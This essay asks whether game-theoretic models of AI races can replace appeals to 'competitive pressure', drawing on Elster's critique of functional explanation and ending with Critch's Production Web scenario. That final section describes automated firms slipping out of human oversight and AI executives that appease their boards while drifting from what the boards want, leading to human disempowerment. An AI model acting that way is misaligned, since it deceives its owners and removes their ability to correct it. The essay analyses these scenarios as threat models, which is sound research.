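# Can game-theoretic models of AI races replace explanations by "competitive pressure"?

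## What is a race story, and what is an equilibrium model?

An AI race is a competition between companies or between states to build and release more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. Many researchers who study AI's dangers think this competition leads developers to take risks they would rather avoid. They usually argue in ordinary prose that rivals are close behind, the pressure is strong, and so safety work suffers. A race story is an informal account of this kind, in which competition pushes AI developers or states towards an outcome that few or none of them want.

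Other researchers analyze the same situation with game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. They build an equilibrium model by listing the players, the choices open to each and how much each values every possible result, and then working out which combination of choices would be stable.

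Race stories are common in the literature on AI risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a sequence in which one company reduces its safety testing to release sooner, others face pressure to match it, and all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay about the same.

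### One story, two tellings

Take a small version. Two AI labs each have a new model nearly ready for release, and both shorten their safety testing.

A writer can explain why the labs test less than they should without describing anyone's decisions, by saying that competition in the industry is intense and that competitive pressure lowers safety.

The same writer could instead explain it by what the two labs, Lab A and Lab B, chose. Each lab's managers want to earn as much as they can from their new model, after subtracting whatever an accident would cost their own company. They can test the model for three months or cut the testing to one month. They believe customers will spend $100 million on models of this type. If the labs release on the same day, each gets half. If one releases two months ahead, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million. The managers also believe that cutting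 the tests adds ten percentage points to the chance of a serious accident with their model, and that such an accident would cost their company $200 million. Cutting the tests therefore adds an expected loss of $20 million (10% of $200 million). Each lab has to decide before it learns the other's decision.

The figures are illustrative, but the explanation now includes people with aims, options and beliefs, and a reader can dispute each of these separately.

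Both accounts depend on a safety–speed tradeoff, the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a developer down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave reasons to expect one. Testing, data curation and research into social effects use money and staff that could have gone into building a less constrained system sooner. But they added that the delay hurts a developer much only if being first is worth a lot, which is not certain. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better.

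### Finding the equilibrium

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoff functions. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, here a lab. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do whenever the player has to choose. Each lab chooses only once, so its strategies are "test in full" and "cut testing". A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values a result. The table below shows payoffs in millions of dollars, with Lab A's first in each cell.

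| | Lab B tests in full | Lab B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests in full** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **Lab A cuts testing** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

The numbers follow from the story. If only Lab A cuts its testing, it takes 80 of the market and expects to lose 20 through accidents, which leaves 60. If both cut testing, they release on the same day, and each takes 50 and expects to lose 20, which leaves 30.

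A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other players. We find Lab A's best responses by holding Lab B's choice fixed and comparing Lab A's two possible payoffs. If Lab B tests in full, Lab A gets 50 by testing and 60 by cutting, so it cuts. If Lab B cuts, Lab A gets 20 by testing and 30 by cutting, so it still cuts. The game is symmetrical, so the same holds for Lab B.

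A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both labs test fully, either could raise its payoff from 50 to 60 by cutting its testing. If only one lab cuts, the other could raise its payoff from 20 to 30 by cutting too. If both cut, a lab that returned to full testing alone would lower its payoff from 30 to 20. The only equilibrium is therefore for both labs to cut their testing.

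Together the labs earn 60, though both would prefer the outcome in which they earn 100. The difference of 40 is the expected loss from accidents. Neither lab gains customers, because they still release on the same day. The calculation therefore reproduces the end of the story in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where everyone is less safe and their relative positions are unchanged, without mentioning pressure. It also leaves out harm to anyone outside the two companies, which could be much larger than 40.

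### What the choices add

The table shows what would change the labs' decision. L is the expected loss from accidents, in millions of dollars, when a lab cuts its testing. If its rival tests, a lab gets 80 − L by cutting and 50 by testing. If its rival cuts, it gets 50 − L by cutting and 20 by testing. The difference is 30 − L in both cases, so the labs cut if L is below 30 and test if it is above 30. A liability law that doubled the cost of an accident to $400 million would raise L to 40, and both labs would then test in full. They would also do so if they discovered that short testing adds twenty points to the chance of an accident rather than ten. If L stayed at 20 but the earlier release won only $60 million of the market, the labs would again test, because cutting would gain a lab $10 million of the market and cost it $20 million in expected accident losses.

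These variations give reason for caution about the general claim that competition lowers safety. Each has two competing labs, and in several of them both labs test in full. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Anyone who appeals to competition has to show what effect it has in the particular setting.

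The table can also show what people disagree about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, one anonymous expert expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another comment in the study was that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident in the United States, because they fear a backlash from the public and regulators. In the game, this is largely a disagreement about the size of L, meaning how much of the damage would fall on the company that caused it.

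Evidence from labs without close rivals could show the account to be false. Suppose Lab B did not exist. Lab A would have the whole market whenever it released, so it would earn 100 by testing in full and 80 by cutting its tests. The account therefore implies that a lab with no close rival tests in full. If such labs cut their tests just as much, the explanation by rivalry would be wrong, at least for them, and another cause, such as impatient investors or overconfidence, would be a better candidate. The explanation by pressure is harder to test, because strong pressure would explain a fall in testing, and weak or offset pressure would explain the lack of one. Unless someone measures the pressure separately from its supposed effect, almost any observation will fit.

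A failed prediction would not by itself show which part of the account was wrong, but there would be few possibilities to check. *Game Theory*, a general reference article, explains that an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium requires either that a player has chosen badly or that some players misperceive the situation. The modeller may also have written down the wrong game.

The exercise also reveals an ambiguity in the original story. In the table, each lab cuts testing whether or not its rival does, so the common claim that labs cut because their rivals do is not quite right. The result changes if the public and the courts would be much harder on a lab that cut its testing alone, so that a lone cutter expects to lose 40 while labs that cut together still expect to lose 20 each. Cutting against a rival that tests then brings 80 − 40 = 40, which is less than the 50 from testing. Cutting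 against a rival that cuts still brings 30, which is more than the 20 from testing. There are now two equilibria, one in which both labs test and one in which both cut, and in the second each lab cuts only because it expects the other to.

Game theorists call the game in the table a prisoner's dilemma and the altered game a stag hunt. Which one a real race resembles depends on the payoffs, which differ from case to case. In the stag hunt, a credible assurance that its rival will test is enough to make a lab test as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance doesn't change the lab's choice, because a lab whose rival tests still earns 60 by cutting and only 50 by testing.

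Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and they fit this scheme closely. Four concern the numbers in the cells: a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for a company that defects alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. The fifth, trust, concerns what each company believes about the others.

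Their paper also warns about the aims that a modeller assigns to the players. They model companies as caring only about profit, though they do not find this plausible, because many of the people who run companies care about what their products do. They defend the assumption as a kind of worst case for safety. They also note that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling, which would make the assumption part of the problem.

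### The charge of vagueness

Race stories matter beyond product launches because accounts of how humanity could gradually lose control of AI rely heavily on similar language. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI systems replace human workers and decision-makers. It says that decision-makers at all levels "will soon face pressures to reduce human involvement", and that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who do not. The paper sketches a mechanism, predicting that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind firms that let AI systems decide. But it mostly leaves open how strong the pressure is and what the people under it want and know.

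One critic makes this objection in the rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, saying the paper isn't concrete enough about how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant states. The critic asks why they would compete so hard that they all end up powerless, if their AI systems do what they want and tell them the truth. The critic also asks how strong the selection for vicious competition is compared with everyone's self-interested reasons not to lose control. These are questions about players and payoffs, even though the notes contain no model.

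In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) has a different complaint, that the gradual scenarios are "insufficiently sociologically specified". They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and they include feedback that reinforces the danger but not feedback that would slow it. Jedlička proposes specifying social mechanisms, including how people interpret a new technology and mobilise against it. A two-lab game would do little to meet this demand, since it contains no voters and no employees who might refuse to go along.

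Both critics ask for mechanisms. A mechanism is the chain of choices and causes that brings about an outcome. Without one, an appeal to pressure can easily become a functional explanation, which explains a practice by one of its effects, such as a benefit to some group or system. "Labs cut testing because the industry needs to grow" is an example. The cuts may well produce growth, but the explanation doesn't show how a benefit to the whole industry leads a manager in one lab to approve a shorter test. The social theorist Jon Elster raised this kind of objection to Marxist theory in the 1980s. By then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* recounts, game theory had made it easy to show how a group's interest and its members' incentives diverge.

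In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch explains the same imagined catastrophe twice, once by the behaviour of many agents and once by competitive pressures. He considers both explanations legitimate and says they conflict no more than chemistry and biology do.

The best general argument for writing the model down comes from Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008). Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one, with hidden assumptions and untested consistency. Making the model explicit lets other people change an assumption and see what follows. A model also doesn't have to predict anything to be useful. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone forecast the time and place of the next one, and a race model could likewise explain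 why labs cut their testing without forecasting when they will.

Epstein also grants that all the best models are wrong, but defends them as fruitful simplifications. Whether a simplification is fruitful varies by case, and for AI races it is far from obvious. Real labs have many more than two options, their managers are unsure of every number in the table, and what they want is disputed. Can explicit game-theoretic models still replace explanations by "competitive pressure", and which parts of the race stories, if any, would they have to leave unchanged?

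## Why did Elster want game theory in place of functional explanation?

In the 1980s, Jon Elster criticised Marxists who often explained a law, a religion or a government policy by saying that capitalism needed it. Elster, who worked sympathetically on Marx for many years, thought this habit had done Marxism lasting damage. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he argued that Marxists had been wrong to borrow functional explanation from mainstream social science and reject game theory. In his view, functional explanation made lazy thinking easy, and game theory suited the Marxists' own interest in exploitation, struggle and alliances.

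Elster was a methodological individualist. He held that explanations of social outcomes must ultimately rest on what individuals want, believe and do. In a passage that *Microfoundations and Marxism* quotes, he called this a form of reductionism and compared the step from institutions to individuals with the step from cells to molecules. The view doesn't imply that people are selfish, and Elster counted the objection that it does among the weaker ones.

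### Five conditions

Elster accepted that many practices bring benefits that nobody planned or noticed, a claim he called the weak functional paradigm. He objected to the main functional paradigm, the claim that these benefits explain why the practices exist. Some sociologists held the strong functional paradigm, the claim that every institution has a function that explains it. *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a blog summary of the article, lists all three.

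Elster did set out what it would take for a functional explanation to succeed. A benefit Y to a group Z explains a practice X only if all of the following hold:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who carry out X do not intend to produce Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise that Y comes from X.
5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

The conditions about intention and recognition exclude cases of ordinary planning. If factory owners pay for a chapel because they expect churchgoing workers to be punctual, their plan explains the chapel without any appeal to functions.

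A functional explanation depends on a feedback loop. An effect comes after its cause, so it can't have produced that cause, but a repeated practice can persist because of its earlier effects. Elster therefore held that functional explanations apply only to patterns of behaviour, not to single events.

Biologists can usually take the feedback loop for granted. Birds with hollow bones fly better, birds that fly better leave more young, and the young inherit hollow bones. Elster's main objection was that social science has no general theory that explains institutions the way natural selection explains organs. Sociologists therefore have to show the loop in each case, which they rarely did.

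### English and Irish workers

Elster worked through an example from Marx in a later essay in *Analytical Marxism* (1986), a collection that Roemer edited. Marx wrote in a letter of 1870 that English workers hated Irish workers as competitors who lowered their standard of life, and that this hostility was the secret of the English working class's weakness. Employers gained from the hostility, and the question is whether their gain explains it.

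Let X be the hostility, Y the weakness of a divided workforce and Z the employers. The hostility plausibly weakened the workforce, which was good for employers, and English workers did not intend to weaken themselves. The first doubtful condition is that employers did not recognize this effect, because Marx went on to say that the ruling classes kept the hostility alive through the press, the pulpit and the comic papers. If they did this knowingly, the explanation is manipulation, and a historian would look for payments and instructions to editors.

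If they did not know, there has to be a feedback loop. For example, employers with divided workforces might have earned more and advertised more, and the papers they advertised in might have happened to be anti-Irish. Those papers would then have outlasted their rivals and spread more hostility. A historian could check each of these links, but Marx did not describe any such loop.

Elster preferred a psychological explanation. People dominated by others can ease their frustration by drawing the main dividing line in society below themselves instead of above. On this account, employers happened to benefit from a division they hadn't created. Elster borrowed the sociologist Georg Simmel's distinction between a ruler who divides others to conquer them and a third party who merely profits when two others quarrel. Elster had little more evidence for this explanation than Marx had for his own. But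 because Elster's explanation is possible, the division could have benefited employers without that benefit explaining it.

These functional explanations were also hard to refute. A Marxist could explain a government policy by its benefit to individual capitalists, to capitalists as a class, or to capitalism itself, which might need a government that sometimes acts against capitalists to look legitimate. One of these explanations would nearly always fit. The time scale was also flexible, since a policy that hurt capitalists now might help them in twenty years.

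Elster replied that a feedback loop can't explain actions whose benefits arrive twenty years later. If a state survives because its actions benefit capitalists, early losses should weaken it before the later gains arrive. Only someone who plans ahead accepts a loss now for a later gain. A functional explanation that relies on distant benefits therefore becomes a conspiracy theory, usually without evidence of conspirators.

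### Why would anyone go on strike?

Marx valued trade unions partly because they organised workers who would one day abolish wage labour. Elster thought that seeing unions as a necessary step towards revolution had distracted Marx from asking why any particular worker would join one. A worker who stays at work while the others strike keeps earning a wage and still benefits from whatever the strike wins.

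Game theory starts from that worker's choice. The table shows two ways in which a worker might rank the possible results.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | The others strike, I work | Everyone strikes |
| **Second** | Everyone strikes | The others strike, I work |
| **Third** | Nobody strikes | Nobody strikes |
| **Worst** | I strike alone | I strike alone |

In the prisoner's dilemma, no worker strikes, although all of them would prefer a general strike to none. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, workers strike if they are confident enough that the others will.

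Strikes do happen, so something must get workers out of the prisoner's dilemma. Elster's 1986 essay considered several possibilities. Workers who deal with each other for years may strike out of long-term self-interest, because they expect the others to retaliate if they don't. Living and working together may also make them care about one another, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Or they may reason badly, for instance by believing that their own decision to strike will make similar people strike too.

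These explanations have different implications. If rational workers stood by each other even when they knew their dealings would end on a fixed date, long-term self-interest could not be the reason. On the last day, self-interested workers would have no retaliation to fear, so they would all defect. Knowing this, they would have no reason to cooperate the day before either, and so on back to the start. Elster recommended first assuming that people are selfish and rational, dropping selfishness if that failed, and dropping rationality only as a last resort.

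Elster acknowledged that game theory takes people's preferences as given, although what people want depends partly on what others do. He also acknowledged that some games have several equilibria, and that the theory gives no reason to expect one of them over the others.

In one of Elster's examples, game theory failed along with functional explanation. When wages rise, firms tend to invent labour-saving methods. The functional explanation was that these inventions serve capital by reducing the demand for workers, which pushes wages back down. But "capital" is shorthand for many separate capitalists, and nobody had suggested that they chose the direction of invention together.

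A single firm has a reason to replace workers with existing machines when wages rise. After that, it has no special reason to look for inventions that save labour more than they save capital, unless it expects wages to keep rising. Whether they do depends on what other firms invent. Steering research in one direction costs money, so a firm profits from looking for labour-saving methods only if the other firms do not. Elster concluded that the game has no solution, meaning no equilibrium that rational firms would settle on without talking to each other. He turned to explanations that did not rely on rational choice alone. The economist Paul David, for example, had suggested that technology improves faster among methods that already use a lot of machinery, and that higher wages push firms towards those methods.

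Elster also noted in a footnote that economists can repeat the functionalists' mistake of pointing to an attractive end state without explaining how anyone gets there. They often assume that an equilibrium will come about without showing that any process of adjustment leads to it or that it is the game's only solution. Elster saw a similar weakness in cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players share gains from joint agreements, because it mostly assumes that groups act rationally.

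The programme did not last long within Marxism. According to *Microfoundations and Marxism*, its rational-choice version won few converts, and even people who still call themselves analytical Marxists have largely abandoned it.

### Cohen's struck match

The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Elster that Marx's central claims were functional explanations, but took this as a reason to defend functional explanation. Marx held that a society's economic structure explains its legal system. Yet the law also affects the economy, since a factory owner controls the factory largely because the law gives the owner that right. Cohen could reconcile these claims only by reading Marx as saying that a society has the laws it does because they sustain its economic structure.

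In his essays in Roemer's collection, Cohen took care not to explain an earlier event by a later one. Suppose that factories in some industry grow larger and that their size cuts costs. The savings come after the growth, so they did not cause it. The explanation is that, before the factories grew, it was already true that larger factories in this industry would be cheaper to run. This relies on the generalisation that whenever growth would cut costs in an industry, its factories grow. Cohen called a generalisation of this kind, with the form "if (if A, then B), then A", a consequence law.

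According to Cohen, someone who has confirmed the law in many industries can use it to explain growth in another without knowing how the prospect of savings led to that growth. A child may know that a match lit because somebody struck it without knowing anything about friction or oxygen. Similarly, someone who knows no genetics but sees many insect species develop resistance to pesticides can reasonably conclude that they develop it because it protects them.

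Cohen called the missing details an elaboration of the explanation, and he gave more than one for the factories. Managers may have known about the savings and expanded on purpose, or some may have expanded for prestige and competition then drove out the firms that stayed small. Elster's conditions would exclude the managers who planned for the savings, so the two men were partly talking about different things.

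Cohen criticized careless functional explanations. He imagined ten communities that are close to falling apart because they lack a religion. A prophet visits all of them, but only one accepts his teaching, because its members like his looks. That community survives and the others perish. Its need for a religion doesn't explain why its members adopted one. Cohen also complained that Marxists treated every action of the state, including welfare payments and legal protection for trade unions, as evidence that the state serves capitalism.

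By 1986 Elster accepted that consequence laws were hard to fault in principle. His remaining objections were mostly practical. A law needs many instances, and capitalism seems to have arisen only once. It is also very hard to tell when an economic system became the best one for developing technology.

A true law may not be explanatory either. The historian Paul Veyne argued that people in the ancient world resigned themselves to their rulers because resignation made great inequality easier to bear. Their resignation was also useful to the rulers, especially where inequality was severe. The law "Whenever resignation would be useful to rulers, it occurs" could then be true merely because inequality produces both the resignation and its usefulness. A law that does reflect a real causal connection may still not explain a particular case, if another cause produced the effect first. The best protection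 against both errors is to identify the steps between cause and effect.

Roemer described the remaining dispute as being about whether an event can be explained without understanding the mechanism. The answer probably depends on how many cases there are. Cohen's position is strong for factories, which have grown in many industries under different conditions, but weak for the rise of capitalism, the sort of thing he most wanted to explain. He admitted he had no good account of how technology selects the economic structure that suits it.

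Cohen also denied that game theory could take over the central task of Marx's theory. Elster had persuaded him that it was very useful for studying the strategies of classes in conflict, but Cohen thought it could explain only how particular struggles went. To explain which class won in the end, he thought, a Marxist had to say which class was best placed to develop production at the time. A game shows what follows from a set of options and payoffs, and even someone who rejects Cohen's answer may reasonably want to know why the players faced those options and payoffs.

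### Microfoundations without reduction

Elster wanted to replace explanations in terms of classes and institutions with microfoundations, which are accounts of how individual actions produce a social pattern. In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright took an anti-reductionist position, which seeks microfoundations but keeps the explanations Elster wanted to replace. They defined methodological individualism as the claim that any explanation using social concepts should in principle reduce to one that mentions only individuals and their properties. They contrasted it with atomism, which gives no explanatory role even to the relations between individuals, and with radical holism, which explains social facts by other social facts as if individuals made no difference.

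Their argument depends on a comparison between the concepts of water and biological fitness. Water is H2O wherever it occurs, so chemists can replace the concept of water with that of H2O. But a giraffe may owe its fitness to a long neck and a frog to a sticky tongue, and there may be no physical property that all fit animals share. Each case of fitness has a physical basis, but a list of those cases would not contain the general facts that biologists state in terms of fitness.

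Social concepts may work in the same way. One firm is profitable because it holds a patent and another because its workers are unusually skilled. Even if we described what the people in each firm did, we would still need the concept of profitability to say why both firms outlasted their competitors. We have to find out by research whether a given social concept has a neat reduction.

*Do we still need microfoundations?* (2015) similarly allows social scientists to theorize about the causal powers of institutions, provided that these powers rest on the activities of individuals in their social setting.

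The disagreement affects who may be treated as a player in a game. Elster warned that the decisions of a firm or a trade union may not be rational, even if all its members are, because they may result from internal bargaining. A strict individualist should therefore be uneasy about a model in which "the firm" chooses, but an anti-reductionist can accept it if someone can explain how the people inside the firm reach such decisions.

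### Feedback as an ordinary cause

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had already treated functional explanation as a kind of causal explanation in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968). In his scheme, when something disturbs a condition that people want to keep steady, the disturbance sets off a practice that restores the condition. A thermostat works the same way, through ordinary cause and effect.

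The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's account of magic in the Trobriand Islands fits the scheme. Malinowski reported that the islanders used magic when they fished on the dangerous, uncertain open sea, but not in the safe inner lagoon. If danger makes people anxious and ritual calms them, they will keep up the ritual where there is danger and let it lapse elsewhere. The explanation can be tested, because magic that was equally common in the lagoon would count against it.

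Stinchcombe also incorporated Marx's interest in power. Where power is very unequal, a practice is more likely to last if it pleases the people who can keep it going or stop it. The feedback loop then runs specifically through the people who benefit, as Elster's conditions require. Stinchcombe and Elster therefore disagreed less about what makes a good functional explanation than about how often social scientists could hope to find one.

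The 2012 summary of Elster's article, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster*, suggests that he gave up on selection too early. Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett have proposed that ideas and habits, or "memes", reproduce and compete much as genes do. In his 1986 essay, Elster replies to arguments of this type that selection takes time, and that a society usually changes too fast for its institutions to catch up with the conditions they are supposedly adapting to. This objection depends on speed, so it will be stronger in some settings than in others. Evolutionary games, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them, model the selection process explicitly.

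In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, Araújo and Ochoa (2025) defend functional arguments along these lines. They distinguish why something is there from how it works. If someone uses a knife to tighten a screw, tightening screws is then the knife's function, but it isn't why knives exist. To explain a practice's existence by its effects, a researcher has to describe a process of selection or reinforcement that favoured the practice because of those effects. They count Stinchcombe's error-correcting loops as explanations of how something works.

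They also call two other theories functionalist, one that conventions arise as solutions to coordination problems and another that norms arise where people share a limited resource. Game theorists have worked on both subjects for decades. So functional explanation and game theory overlap more than Elster supposed, and a game-theoretic model can be a functional argument that specifies its mechanism.

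### Can an equilibrium explain without individuals?

Two further arguments suggest that game theory is less individualist than Elster believed. One comes from the philosophy of biology, where Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, distinguished tracing an event's actual causes from showing that it would have happened whichever of many possible paths led to it.

The standard example is the ratio of males to females, which is close to one to one in many species. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out the reasoning, which the biologist R. A. Fisher made famous in 1930. Suppose 200 males and 100 females produce 600 young. Each of the young has one mother and one father, so females average six offspring and males average three. Parents with an inherited tendency to have daughters will therefore have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency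 will spread. Females then become more common, and the advantage shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. The same reasoning applies in reverse if females are more common.

This explains the ratio without using any population's history. The explanation holds whichever sex was once more common and whichever parents had which young. Fisher had no evidence of genes that affect the sex ratio when he built his model, which gives some support to Cohen's claim that people can explain things before they know the details. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, goes further, arguing that many equilibrium models explain without accurately representing the actual causes.

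However, the sex-ratio argument includes a process that pushes the population towards the equilibrium. Without that process, Elster's complaint about economists would apply. The argument also works because every starting point with both sexes present leads to the same equilibrium. In the assurance game, whether everyone or nobody strikes depends on what the workers expected of each other beforehand, so the history matters again.

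The other argument, about competition, comes from Debra Satz and John Ferejohn's "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994), which Protevi (2016) summarises in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Rational choice theory is doubtful as psychology, because people often settle for an option that is good enough and their preferences can be inconsistent. Yet the theory predicts the behaviour of firms fairly well, and it predicts the behaviour of political parties better than that of individual voters.

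Satz and Ferejohn attribute this to the setting. A firm in a competitive market has to behave roughly as if it were maximising profit, or it goes out of business. It will do much the same whether its owner is greedy or loves the product and wants to go on making it. An observer can therefore work out the firm's interests from its position in the market, without asking what anyone there thinks. They hold that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

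If Satz and Ferejohn are right, game theory often succeeds because the constraints on the players explain most of the result, and the players' beliefs and desires could vary a good deal without changing it. Elster's individualism would not lead us to expect this. Satz and Ferejohn still require a structural explanation to be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do.

Their argument also reintroduces the feedback loop. Competition makes owners' psychology unimportant only if it quickly removes or corrects the firms that do something else. A firm with thin margins and many rivals may have no choice, but one with large reserves or patient investors can follow its owner's convictions for years. We have to know those convictions to explain what that firm does.

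### What a replacement has to deliver

An account that is to replace a functional explanation, or a general appeal to pressure, should:

- name the actors and describe their options, beliefs and aims, with some evidence for these besides the outcome itself;
- show how their choices add up to the outcome, and how they arrive at this equilibrium if there are others;
- trace the feedback loop wherever it relies on selection or on a benefit to a group, and show that the loop works fast enough;
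- say under what conditions the outcome would not occur, so that others can test it against rival explanations;
- explain the same thing as the account it replaces, and admit which parts of the situation it takes as given.

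## Which steps of the AI stories lack a mechanism?

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a hard case for these requirements. It tells several stories in which competing companies bring about human extinction, but describes hardly any of the companies' decisions in detail. Critch thinks the details matter less than they seem to. He argues that some processes, which he calls RAAPs, tend to the same result whichever agents carry out their steps.

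Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone may end up at the front choosing the route. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

### The Production Web

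In Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all their work, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction and utilities, until together they can run without outside input. One firm develops a version of the software that does engineering. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all of these firms' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

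For a while people benefit from very cheap goods. But the firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Low prices also make it hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the factories and cannot shut them down. The firms then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

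Critch retells the story with the roles changed, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, while countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. Critch attributes the shared ending to a control loop, a feedback process that keeps a system on course when something disturbs it. He argues that humans are slow, and that competitive pressure keeps rewarding fast production processes and eliminating slow ones.

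### Is this a functional explanation?

The ending doesn't meet Elster's conditions for a functional explanation because it benefits nobody, since the shareholders die along with everyone else. The spread of automation comes closer to meeting them. Automated firms produce more and grow, and their rivals copy them or shrink, so automation spreads because of one of its effects, higher output.

Even here, ordinary planning explains much of what happens. The managers buy the software because they know it raises profits. Selection is needed to explain the outcome only where managers refuse, and then it matters how quickly refusing ruins the firm. One reader of the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy will always make the most efficient change, although large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

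The objection also applies to the idea of a control loop. A thermostat corrects a room that is too hot as well as one that is too cold, but Critch's loop pushes only towards more automation. Real competition can also push towards less, because a firm that automates badly loses customers to one that kept its staff. The direction depends on what buyers and owners reward.

The retellings also don't establish that the process is robust. Critch wrote all of them, and they show only that he can imagine several routes to one ending. Fisher's argument about the sex ratio is stronger because it identifies a force that leads to the same result from different starting points. Critch would need to show that firms that still consult people would keep losing ground until none were left.

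Game theory can model agent-agnostic processes. The game between the two labs that cut their testing stays the same if the labs swap names. The walk to the restaurant is a game too. If each walker would rather eat with the others than alone, the best response is to go wherever the rest are going, and every restaurant they all find acceptable is a possible equilibrium. This explains why the straggler returns and why it is easier to redirect the group than to detach one member. Critch lists the racing-to-the-precipice model, which has explicit players and payoffs, as an example of a RAAP.

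Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept of an agent-agnostic process and commented on the post as tkgilbert, explained it in terms of roles. He wrote that the relation between producers and consumers explains more about such a process than the identity of any particular firm. He would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the industry is likely to capture its regulators and whether unions exist. A game-theoretic modeller needs the same information, because these facts determine the players' options and payoffs.

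### Why would companies stop serving their shareholders?

In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how the firms come to "maximize production" if their AI systems do what the owners want. He argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. It would then give the proceeds to its shareholders, who would spend some of them on staying alive. He asked at which decision this goes wrong, and why the automated chief executive doesn't explain what is happening to the board if the board is worried.

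Critch answered with a sequence of choices. At first the board holds regular check-ins with the automated executive to correct its understanding of what the board wants. The check-ins are slow, and the company begins to lose business to rivals that hold fewer, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never agree to, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

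This account has players, options and aims, and it works much like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are ten boards, and each gains 10 by dropping its check-ins, whatever the others do. Each board that drops them also causes 30 in damage, split equally among all ten, so it bears 3 of that damage itself and has a net gain of 7. But if all ten drop their check-ins, each gains 10 and suffers 30 in damage, which leaves it 20 worse off than if all had kept them. With only two boards, each would bear 15 of the damage it caused, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so both would keep their check-ins.

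With the same numbers, competition no longer explains a board's decision once the damage from that decision rises above 100. The board's own share then rises above 10, and it would do better to restore its check-ins even if no other board did. In Critch's story, the damage eventually includes the death of every board member. To continue that far, the boards would have to underestimate the danger, see it too late, or be unable to restore their check-ins. Competition doesn't imply any of these, though all are possible.

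tkgilbert considered market failure the most likely route to disaster and thought it might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Critch, however, listed antitrust law among the things that keep boards from agreeing. In the example, breaking up large firms would add boards to the game, and each would bear a smaller share of the damage it causes, so antitrust action could conflict with efforts to help boards agree.

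Christiano objected that the story depends on a technical failure that Critch had expected companies to fix. He said that a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of a misaligned system. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way. The two men disagreed about whether owners could still correct them.

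### How much would it cost to keep human values?

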